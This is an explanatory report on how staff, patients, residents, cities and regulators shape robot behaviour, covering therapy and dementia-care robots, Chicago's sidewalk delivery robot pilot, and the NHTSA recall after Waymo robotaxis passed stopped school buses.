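In both deployments, the professionals were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions when the teaching ended, yet they approved of what it did alone immediately afterwards. They may have rejected acceptable suggestions because they would have chosen something else. The instructor implied this when he said that the robot's suggestions might differ from his own without being wrong. He also thought of the robot as a colleague he was training, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

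Runners could tap an icon to say they felt good, OK or not great, but the instructor taught the robot how to respond. The children did not teach the robot either.

### Three feedback loops in children's therapy

*Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that leads children through exercises in a psychiatric clinic, a surgical ward and an outpatient physiotherapy practice in Germany. A team of 14, including computer scientists, doctors, therapists and a nurse, developed it over three years. Feedback reached the software through three loops, with the shorter ones nested inside the longer ones.

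| Loop | Who takes part | What comes out of it | A change of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: as needed, online or by email | Developers and therapists | Corrections to exercises | The team dropped all four coordination exercises planned for the psychiatric clinic, because the robot could not shift its weight well enough |
| Medium: weekly | Developers only | A ranked list of tasks, then new software | Therapists can build their own exercise programmes instead of using a fixed one |
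| Large: monthly team meetings, quarterly site visits and one workshop with ward staff | The whole team, with patients on some visits | Requests, faults found on site, and staff training | The team removed unreliable heart-rate watches, and made the robot turn back to face the child after floor exercises |

Dyck and colleagues do not record which loop led to which change, so the last column matches loops to changes by subject. The medium loop probably matters most, because its participants decide which requests to act on first, and no therapist attends. Therapists see the results at the next monthly meeting and can object then, which limits the damage from a bad decision to about a month.

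Patients had less influence than staff because they mainly took part by trying out prototypes, but they did get one feature restricted. The robot used a separate camera to recognise whether a child was doing the exercise, and some children disliked being filmed. The team now uses the camera only if the patient agrees, and therapists in the psychiatric clinic supervise through a window in the door. The robot is worse at telling whether a child is keeping up without the camera, but the team accepted this to make the children more comfortable.

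When staff cannot fix a fault, the developers log in remotely, but the hospital's internet connection is not always good enough. A study of how well patients and staff accept the robot was still running when the paper came out.

### What carers could change in dementia care

*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that gives carers more direct influence over what it says. The robot talks with people with dementia about photographs from their own lives. Carers use a website to upload the pictures and stories, and to answer questions about what matters to the person, including activities, meals, medicines, mobility and personal care. A language model uses this material to generate the robot's speech. A daughter could therefore correct a name or add a note about a painful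 subject before the next session, without asking an engineer.

Carers could change what the robot talked about, but they had no setting for the slower pace or longer pauses that some residents needed. Zhao and colleagues propose adding one to a future version. They also say that carers' feedback led them to refine the length of sessions, the choice of photographs and the way the robot recovers from problems, but they do not describe these changes in detail or report their effects.

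The team tried the robot at two senior centres, and then with people in assisted living and memory care. The main trials took place between July and September 2025. The results cover 12 people, 11 of whom had dementia. The team had to exclude five other older adults because their signed consent forms were missing.

The clearest measured improvement came from new hardware. Early trials had shown that the robot was slow to reply, so engineers attached a faster computer and better microphones. The average delay fell from 9.3 to 5.9 seconds, which matters because a long pause can interrupt someone recalling a memory or make them anxious. People with dementia who used the faster version looked at the robot more, but they stayed on topic in 55% of their turns, compared with 64% for the slower version, and said less about their own lives. Only five people used the faster version and six the slower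 one, so these differences in behaviour may just reflect who was in each group.

### When staff do not want the robot

Staff at some sites objected to having a robot at all. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes two such cases, both involving a talking robot head that answers questions in several languages. In one, a university's student services centre agreed to host the robot in January 2024, but its management changed shortly beforehand and the new managers cancelled. The researchers spent months rebuilding the relationship. They showed videos and every dialogue the robot might have to the staff, and the centre hosted it just before the 2024/25 academic year.

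In the second case, the staff who run the drop-in service at a Scottish charity for refugees, asylum seekers and migrant workers objected to the robot. They had never seen it and could not imagine how it would fit in a room full of volunteers and visitors. They warmed to it after a demonstration but asked for it to go in the lounge, where visitors could choose whether to approach it.

The staff also changed the robot's job. A manager suggested that it could help refugees enrol in English courses, but staff were reluctant to give it access to their database, and the colleges did not cooperate. The staff eventually chose to have it explain how to use a free bike hire scheme, because visitors struggled with the technical instructions in English. That deployment was under way when the paper appeared.

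The charity's staff were unusually influential, probably because they were free to refuse. The lead researcher's two years of volunteering there also helped, and few robot suppliers could match that.

People can often influence either whether an organisation uses a robot or how the robot behaves, but not both. The fitness instructor shaped almost everything the running coach said, but the researchers had already decided to build it. Foster, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Including Front-Line Workers as Primary Stakeholders in Public-Space HRI*. A university's managers wanted a robot to answer IT questions. The researchers shadowed two support workers for three hours each and found that visitors also asked about directions, toilets and printers, so they added those topics.

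When the same robot spent a day in the university library, a staff member told the researchers, "It is threatening my job." The worker was questioning whether the library should have the robot, which is a decision for managers, and changing the robot's answers would not have met that objection. Workers who get no answer may decide for themselves whether to use a robot. Foster and colleagues cite a Japanese care home where staff stopped using a robot called Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room left them less time with residents.

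### Where residents, staff and relatives disagree

The people around a robot may also want different things from it. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) consulted 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they asked people to pick the most important of 14 values, such as safety and privacy, for each of the robot's tasks.

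| Situation | Residents | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | Did not ask for the robot to persuade them | All wanted the robot to encourage the resident first, then accept the refusal |
| A resident wants to walk back alone | Some preferred this | Caregivers objected where a resident cannot judge the danger |
| The robot makes small talk | Seemed willing to let it know their hobbies and past jobs | All the relatives opposed giving it information about the family |
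| A resident confides in the robot | One expected it to keep the conversation confidential | Caregivers wanted to hear about the resident's physical and mental condition |
| The robot shows respect | It should accept their decisions | Two relatives thought it should be polite but have some authority |

Residents also disagreed with each other. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. A setting for each resident would solve this but would not help the relatives, who objected to the robot having any information about them.

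Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should let a resident walk back alone and notify the staff. This is sensible when the resident might fall, but the robot is then also reporting on the resident. A resident who knows that the therapist will hear about every refusal may feel less free to refuse. Zhong and Schmiedel also recommend asking for consent before the robot shares health information, but this protects only residents who can understand the request.

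These opinions came from one home and were about a robot not yet in use. Because each group had so few people, the study can show that such disagreements exist, but not how common they are.

### Formal rights at work

In some countries, workers can give feedback through elected representatives without being invited to a workshop. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council can demand more on some subjects than on others.

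| Subject | What the council can demand | If the employer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for new technology, including AI | Early information, and consultation while the plan can still change | The employer can go ahead after consulting |
| Assessing an AI system | An outside expert, paid for by the employer | A labour court can settle who the expert is and the cost |
| Technology that can monitor staff | An agreement before the employer introduces it | A conciliation board decides |
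| Preventing accidents and protecting health | An agreement on how the employer meets its legal duties | A conciliation board decides |
| Major changes that could seriously disadvantage staff, in companies with more than 20 employees | Negotiations, and usually compensation for those affected | The board can impose compensation but cannot forbid the change |

The monitoring rule is probably the most useful one for robots. The Act refers to devices intended to monitor behaviour or performance, but German courts apply the rule to any device that can do so. A delivery robot that films corridors and logs who paused it usually qualifies, even if the employer bought it only to carry linen. The council can therefore insist on rules about what the robot records, who sees the recordings and how long the employer keeps them. If the council and the employer cannot agree, they go to a board with equal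 numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

The safety rule can affect how the robot moves, for example by requiring a risk assessment where robots and people share a corridor. Neither rule lets the council reject a robot just because staff dislike it. But an employer who wants to start using robots in March has good reason to listen to a council that could withhold agreement on data rules until June. Public bodies and church-run institutions, including many hospitals and care homes, come under separate laws with their own staff representatives.

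Collective agreements can restrict which machines employers use. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. It raises wages by about 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce semi-automated machines, such as cranes that do part of the stacking by themselves, but only with protections for dockworkers' jobs.

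The contracts that the Culinary Workers Union won from large Las Vegas casino companies in late 2023 are less restrictive. Employers can introduce new technology but must give notice, and workers who lose their jobs to it receive $2,000 per year worked.

Both unions bargained mainly over whether machines may replace people, and on what terms. Clauses on replacement are little help to a waiter whose path a delivery robot keeps blocking. He would have to raise the problem with his manager, or with a safety committee if it were dangerous.

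### Whether the robots got better

Few of these studies measured whether a robot behaved better after someone gave feedback. The gym study came closest, because the same ten runners tried both the taught robot and the one with fixed rules. But the taught robot could work alone only after weeks of teaching, when the runners already knew it well and their sessions were harder. Dyck and colleagues list many changes but don't compare the robot before and after them. Each person in the dementia study had only one session, so nobody returned to see whether a complaint had made any difference.

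The researchers' presence also makes the results look better than they might in ordinary use. In the dementia trials, a researcher and the person's carer stayed in the room. The care sites' Wi-Fi did not work reliably with the robot in any phase, so the team brought its own router. Staff on their own might not have been able to start the robot. People also tend to be polite about a machine when its makers are present.

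The samples are too small to rule out frequent faults. The faster dementia robot completed all its interactions without technical interruptions, but only five people used it. Even if a fault disrupted one session in three, five people in a row would avoid it about 13% of the time.

A care home could run a better test with existing technology. It could count how often the robot talks over residents during two ordinary weeks, change the length of the robot's pauses, and count again for two weeks with the same residents. A second unit that kept the old setting would show whether any change came just from residents getting used to the robot.

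### People who are afraid to complain or cannot

None of these studies set out to measure whether people feared reprisal for complaining, but some of their methods gave people a reason to hold back criticism. In the Swiss home, a care worker sat in on the residents' discussion group. A resident who relies on that worker for help with washing and dressing may not want to criticise a robot that the staff hope will save them work.

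Workers have similar reasons to keep quiet, especially if their manager chose the robot. The kitchen staff in the Danish hospital who secretly switched robots off may have found that safer than complaining. German law forbids employers from treating employees worse for complaining, and lets the works council take up a complaint on the employee's behalf. Even without a council, a hospital can accept anonymous reports, because an engineer can usually diagnose a fault without knowing who reported it.

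The robot's log can reveal who made an anonymous report if staff have to use a personal login to pause the robot. Recording only the person's role, such as porter or nurse, would solve that. Anonymous reports make it harder for the engineer to ask questions, so it helps if a safety representative passes the report on and can take questions back to the person who made it.

It is harder to get feedback from patients who cannot easily speak, and researchers often leave them out. The dementia trials accepted only people in the early stages, without severe communication difficulties, and with a carer willing to take part. This excluded people in later stages and many people without family, who are the least able to complain about a robot.

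Automatic measurements cannot replace people's feedback. Zhao and colleagues also tested software that rates how engaged people are from their speech and from video. One woman over 85 was resistant and agitated before her session began, and it ended after four exchanges. The software recorded her as looking towards the robot 100% of the time. Her score for staying on topic was zero, so the two scores together gave a better picture, but the gaze score alone would have placed her among the most engaged.

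The people with her could see that she was upset. A carer who notices such signs should be able to end the session without justifying it, and should record what happened so that somebody reconsiders using the robot if it happens again. Carers can also misread people, and they have a reason to let a session run on, since a robot that occupies one resident for half an hour frees them to help others. Someone who gains nothing from the robot, such as a relative or an independent advocate, should therefore read these notes regularly and have the power to stop the sessions.

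## How residents and councils influence sidewalk delivery robots

A pedestrian who dislikes a delivery robot on the sidewalk may have nobody to tell, whereas a care home resident can at least tell a carer who knows where the robot came from. Pedestrians can still help or hinder the robot in front of them. Passers-by in Chicago have freed robots stuck in snow, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and companies have reported finding robots flipped over. These actions affect one robot for a few minutes. To make lasting changes to where the robots go or how they behave, residents have to persuade a company, a city agency or an elected official.

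### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's city council approved a pilot for "personal delivery devices" in 2022. Each company needs an Emerging Business Permit from the city's business department, which manages the pilot's terms with the transportation department, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. The city licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched in September 2025. By spring 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, carrying restaurant orders at up to 5 miles an hour. A person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026).

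The transportation department wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk. In 2022, Grocery Dive reported that the city would probably assess the pilot halfway through and review residents' submissions to 311, the city's service line. The city does not appear to have published any evaluation since. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

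### The petition and the complaints

Josh Robertson, who lives on Chicago's North Side, started a petition in autumn 2025 after his family had to step out of a robot's way. He wants the city to pause the pilot until it publishes safety and accessibility findings, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported the first 800 signatures. Later counts come from Axios, the petition page (No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025)), MyJoyOnline and CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026).

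| Date | Signatures | Entries in the petition's incident field |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Over 800 | |
| 8 December 2025 | Over 2,350 | Over 350 |
| 17 February 2026 | Over 3,600 | Over 900 |
| June 2026 | About 4,400 | |
| October 2026 | Over 4,600 | |

The 900 entries include reports of collisions, obstruction and problems with access, as well as worries about surveillance, so the total is not a count of accidents. The most common complaint in November was that robots stopped in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk.

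By contrast, the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, in nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the permit requires companies to report injuries, and making someone wait at a crossing is not an injury. The mileage is also too low to rule out rare but serious accidents. By the rule of three, even 30,000 miles without a serious injury would show only that the rate was probably below one in 10,000 miles.

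Even injuries can be hard to count. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him.

In December 2025, Chicago added a category for delivery robots to 311, which the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes as the city's main channel for non-emergency requests and complaints. The new category let residents complain to the city rather than only to the companies or to a campaign against the robots. But the city does not seem to have published how many complaints it has received or what happened to them. Unlike residents, city staff can compare the complaints with the companies' accounts, because they review monthly reports from Coco and Serve.

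Washington, DC's transportation department (DDOT) instead asks people to report dangerous or illegal operation to the company, using the contact details displayed on each robot. This is probably the quicker way to get a stuck robot moved, since the company can act at once. A city can also run its own complaint line, which is better for recurring problems if someone tallies the complaints.

### What the ward survey can show

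Each of Chicago's 50 wards elects an alderman to the city council. In early 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to cover all of the 1st Ward, which includes parts of West Town, Wicker Park and Logan Square. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, asked residents for their views before deciding, as CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* reported. He held a meeting with both companies and then circulated an online survey.

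About 500 people had responded when La Spata announced his decision, and nearly 83% of them "strongly disagreed" with letting the robots operate beyond the eastern border of Wicker Park, according to Futurism. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep operating in the part of the ward it already served. The number of responses later passed 750, with nearly 84% strongly opposed, or 91% once he included responses from outside the ward. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*, which gives these later figures, describes the question as whether to share sidewalks with robots at all. That is a different question, because someone could accept the existing robots but not want more.

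The 84% figure may not reflect the ward's opinion, even though it barely changed as responses came in. People chose whether to answer, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to. Collecting more responses reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. If strongly opposed residents were about five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the result would be 84% even if only half the ward were strongly opposed. If they were 12 times as likely to respond, 30% would be enough.

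Roughly 630 people objected strongly enough to fill in the survey form, and supporters, who could also have filled it in, did not respond in similar numbers. This seems a reasonable basis for refusing an expansion, since residents lose nothing they already have and La Spata can change his mind later. It would be a weaker basis for withdrawing a service that people already use.

A random sample of 400 residents would measure the ward's opinion to within about five percentage points. But if 2% of residents used wheelchairs, the sample would include only about eight of them, so La Spata would have to consult them separately.

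A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Alderman Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was among the first to get the robots, told Axios that he had received only a handful of questions about them. His constituents may not mind the robots, or they may not have thought to write to him.

### What changed, and what prompted it

La Spata's refusal changed where the robots could go. Changes to how they move came after failures that people had caught on video.

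On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later, a Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three of the robot's sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer round a post by going through the shelter. Both explanations appear in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a press report republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory.

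Serve updated its robots' software to slow them down near bus shelters. This makes a collision less damaging and gives the robot more time to react, but it does not help the sensors detect glass, and it may not help at a glass shopfront. A doctoral student at the laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor that could detect it, since sound does not pass through glass as light does. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looks clear, but this depends on each operator remembering the rule.

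On Monday, 31 August, several Coco robots blocked a sidewalk in Lincoln Park. A runner filmed them, and the video went viral. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made the robots change route simultaneously as they left their station. It said it had cleared them within minutes and had since "solved" the routing behaviour and added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The statement does not describe the safeguards, so outsiders cannot check them.

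| Prompt | What changed | Kind of change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Ward meeting and survey | Coco and Serve did not expand there | Service area | Weeks |
| Serve's shelter crash | Robots slow down near bus shelters | Robots' movement | Serve says it began immediately |
| Coco's shelter crash | New instructions and training for operators | Company procedure | Within about six weeks |
| Coco's cluster | New routing and unspecified safeguards | Robots' movement | Within four days |
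| Petition | No pause | None documented | Over a year so far |
| Complaints to 311 | Unknown | None documented | About a year so far |

The last three columns rely largely on the companies' own accounts. The city added the 311 category while the petition was gaining attention, so the petition may have had indirect effects, but no official seems to have said so. There also seems to be no public record of a software change that followed an individual's complaint.

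If companies respond mainly to viral videos, they will fix dramatic faults before small daily obstructions, even when the obstructions inconvenience more people over a year.

La Spata's refusal also did not apply outside his ward. Chicago had banned the robots' expansion only in particular areas, although the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) reported in May that the city had banned it. In early December, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

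On 9 October 2026, two customers filed separate class actions against Coco and Serve, alleging that the robots had scanned their faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Both men said they had ordered through a delivery app without choosing a robot. The companies deny collecting biometric data, according to La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*. If the customers win, the companies may have to change what the robots record or how they ask for consent. The lawsuits are much less likely to affect how the robots share the sidewalk.

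### Disabled pedestrians

A stopped robot that people who walk easily can usually step around may block a wheelchair user, especially if it is on the ramp that leads up from the road. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described getting stuck in a busy street because a delivery robot blocked the ramp as she was crossing. The university paused its robot trial, which it could do quickly because it had agreed to host the robots and could withdraw its permission.

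Most of the public evidence on this subject in Chicago is second-hand. Robertson told CBS News that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches had reported problems through his petition, including some collisions. He does not speak for a disability organisation, and the petition entries do not show how often such problems occur. The safety and accessibility findings he has requested from the city would help establish that.

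Disabled people's own representatives had more influence in Toronto. In 2021 the city's Accessibility Advisory Committee recommended banning the robots, and the AODA Alliance, a disability rights group in Ontario, campaigned for a ban. They argued that robots could trip blind pedestrians, who might not notice them in time, and obstruct people with limited mobility. The council banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes that year.

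Robots could also help some disabled pedestrians. Coco says it sends sidewalk hazard data to BlindSquare, a navigation app for people who are blind or have low vision. The data might help warn a user about a hole in the pavement, but it would not make up for a robot blocking their way.

### The case for the robots

Coco and Serve argue mainly that their robots replace cars. A Serve spokesperson told Axios that cars make about 90% of short-distance deliveries, and that taking them off the road makes streets safer and cuts congestion and emissions. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asked opponents whether they would prefer their neighbour's burrito to arrive by car. The question is fair, because a car can kill a pedestrian far more easily than a small robot moving at walking pace.

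The companies probably overstate the number of car trips saved. In Glendale, California, a Serve representative said that 20,000 robot deliveries had saved as many car trips. If cars handle 90% of such deliveries, the figure would be closer to 18,000. It would be lower still if some customers would otherwise have walked to the restaurant or not ordered, or if a driver would have carried two orders at once. A city could get a better estimate by asking the delivery apps how couriers carried similar orders before the robots arrived.

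The benefits and drawbacks also affect different people. Fewer cars help people crossing the road, but robots take up pedestrians' space on the sidewalk. The same pedestrian may experience both effects on one walk.

Serve also told CBS News (*Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*) that over 99% of its deliveries go smoothly. If that rate held for the 17,000 deliveries it had made in Glendale by then, up to 170 did not go smoothly. The figure also doesn't measure how the robots affected bystanders along the way.

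Some residents like the robots. Carlotta Trevino, who lives in Lakeview East, said they stop for people, move out of the way and obey crossing lights. Her one objection was that they take people's jobs. Bayard Elfvin, whose company's security camera recorded the Serve crash, said the robots don't bother him but "have some issues to work out". People also ask Serve to name robots after their loved ones.

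### Glendale and the limits of a city without permits

Glendale had no rules for delivery robots when they arrived. At a council meeting on 31 March 2026, Councilmember Vartan Gharpetian asked how many there were and said nobody knew anything about them. According to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*, the council voted 3–2 to have staff bring back a temporary ban for it to consider. Serve's Kashani says the company never enters a city without first engaging with officials, but Serve acknowledged that Glendale's leaders had been caught off guard.

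The robots kept running while city staff met the operators, studied neighbouring cities' rules and surveyed 38 businesses. The 13 restaurants that used robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10, while several shops worried about safety and crowding. In July, the council decided against an immediate moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a pilot instead, as Butcher, in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*, reports. (The Los Angeles Times had reported in May that the city had already imposed a moratorium.)

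The council adopted a one-year pilot in September. According to Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, two operators may each run 30 robots once they sign agreements with the city, which can be cancelled for any reason with 30 days' notice. Councilmember Elen Asatryan supported the robots but pressed for companies to respond more quickly when they break down. Before the pilot, the city had no agreement in which it could set a deadline for responding.

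A permit or agreement lets a city set conditions on delivery robots instead of removing them. The city can cap their number, keep them off narrow sidewalks, require insurance or set a time limit for collecting a broken robot. If a company breaks a condition, the city can suspend its permit or refuse to renew it. Without a permit scheme, officials can ask the company to behave differently or use general laws against obstruction, but they would have to pass new rules before they could enforce specific conditions. A ban is the easiest rule to write because it requires almost no knowledge of how the robots work.

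Permit powers are much less useful without data. To keep robots away from crowded places at busy times, officials need to know which places and times cause trouble. To check whether companies are obeying, they also need to know which company runs each robot and where it has been. A city without this information can still enforce a total ban, because any robot on the sidewalk is a violation. San Francisco's approach, which limits robots to less busy parts of the city, takes more information to design and enforce.

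Toronto's ban protects pedestrians from obstruction without requiring them to report it, but it also prevents the city from learning whether slower robots, or a small number on wide sidewalks, would be acceptable. Kashani told the Los Angeles Times that more than 20 American states have passed laws broadly permitting sidewalk robots. Some cities in those states may lack the legal power to ban the robots, though cities there can often still restrict their speed, their weight or the streets they use.

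Chicago has permits and monthly reports, so it could set much more precise requirements. For example, it could require both companies to slow their robots near bus shelters, instead of leaving Coco to rely on its operators' training. It could also require them to answer 311 complaints within a week and state what they changed.

The pilot's end date gives the city leverage over the companies. The robots must stop after May 2027 unless the council acts, even if opponents lack a majority for a ban, so the companies need the council's support to continue. Aldermen could make that support depend on conditions like these. To choose the conditions well, they would need the 311 counts and the companies' monthly reports, and residents would need to see both before the vote.

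## Incident reports, investigations and software recalls

Because Texas reserves the regulation of robotaxis to the state, Austin cannot set conditions for them as Chicago can for the delivery robots on its sidewalks. When Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in Austin in 2025, any lasting change depended on the company and on NHTSA, the national vehicle safety regulator.

### How NHTSA hears of a fault

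NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to a list of manufacturers and operators, according to the Department of Transportation. These companies must report a crash within five days if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

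Under the 2025 amendment, makers of cars whose drivers must keep watching the road no longer have to report a crash just because the car had to be towed, a change that Consumer Reports criticised. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, to collect the reports for three more years, with modifications.

The order works quickly for crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that an investigation opened the day after the filing.

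Under the order, a company does not have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without crashing. NHTSA learned of the first Waymo case from the news and opened its evaluation 25 days after the event. At that point it had one media report and no complaints, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint, but this channel works better for private cars than for robotaxis. An owner will notice if their car brakes for no reason every week, while a passer-by usually sees a given robotaxi only once and cannot tell whether a mistake it made was a fluke.

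### From an evaluation to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation normally starts with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which it collects reports of incidents and questions the manufacturer. If the evidence suggests a safety defect, it can open an *engineering analysis*, which may include its own tests, and then ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can hear its arguments, make a formal decision and order a remedy. The manufacturer can contest that order in court. Few cases go that far, because most manufacturers recall their vehicles when asked, or earlier.

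Companies often call these recalls voluntary, and the decision to recall may be, but the manufacturer is then legally required to describe the defect and the remedy in a public report and repair the affected vehicles free of charge. It must also write to the owners of privately owned cars. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no other owners to notify.

NHTSA can also compel companies to answer questions. In a letter to Waymo on 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked for every known incident from the past three years, with video, the car's planned paths and its predictions of what others would do. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, and when a remote assistant could let a car proceed past one. An incomplete or late answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million.

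The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and dangerous incidents. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that it has no enforcement authority, but that companies typically adopt its recommendations.

| | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Regulate vehicle safety | Find probable causes |
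| Can demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Can require a remedy | Yes, after a formal process | No |
| Usual result | A recall or a closed file | A public report with recommendations |
| Role in the school bus case | Evaluation from October 2025; review of the remedy from November 2026 | Investigation from January 2026 |

When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, the department must reply in writing within 90 days. It may refuse, but it has to give its reasons.

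Neither agency would deal with the robot blocking a hospital corridor. American workers can report a dangerous machine to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which can order their employer to remove the hazard. Because it regulates employers, its order would protect one hospital but leave robots of the same model unchanged in others.

### The Waymo school bus case

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that a feature meant to stop its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles had come into conflict with the duty to wait for school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road, although the bus's flashing lights and extended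 stop arm required it to stay stopped.

On 22 September, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. Video of the event appeared in the news, and NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 17 October.

Waymo's engineers were investigating the problem that month too, because their own monitoring showed more cars passing buses. They found the cause, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November.

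Meanwhile, the Austin Independent School District had found the same problem. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, but the Atlanta case prompted the district to check its bus camera recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations. The first was on 19 August, the first day of school, and the last on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

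On 5 November, Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and refused.

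All five violations took place by 14 November, when some cars still lacked the update, so they are weak evidence that the fix had failed. But on the day Waymo began installing the updates, it assured the district that they were already in place, and the district had no way to check which cars had the new software.

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, which was better evidence that its fix was not working. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. The company announced the recall that Friday and said it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

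Every car had received the new software more than three weeks earlier, so the recall did not change any of them. It served a legal and public function by requiring Waymo to state what had gone wrong and what it had done about it. NHTSA could later check the remedy against that statement.

The district also helped Waymo test its cars in December, lending the company seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

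### What the recall did not cover

The recall dealt with one fault, but the cars were passing school buses for more than one reason. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations must have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not identified. The earliest violations also happened before the faulty software was widely released. Waymo's update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but the recall report does not describe them.

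An event on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin in clear weather at about 7:55 a.m. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three human-driven cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road.

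The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human-driven car went by. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. NHTSA had asked about this risk in its December letter, nearly six weeks earlier, but Waymo's answer was not due until 20 January.

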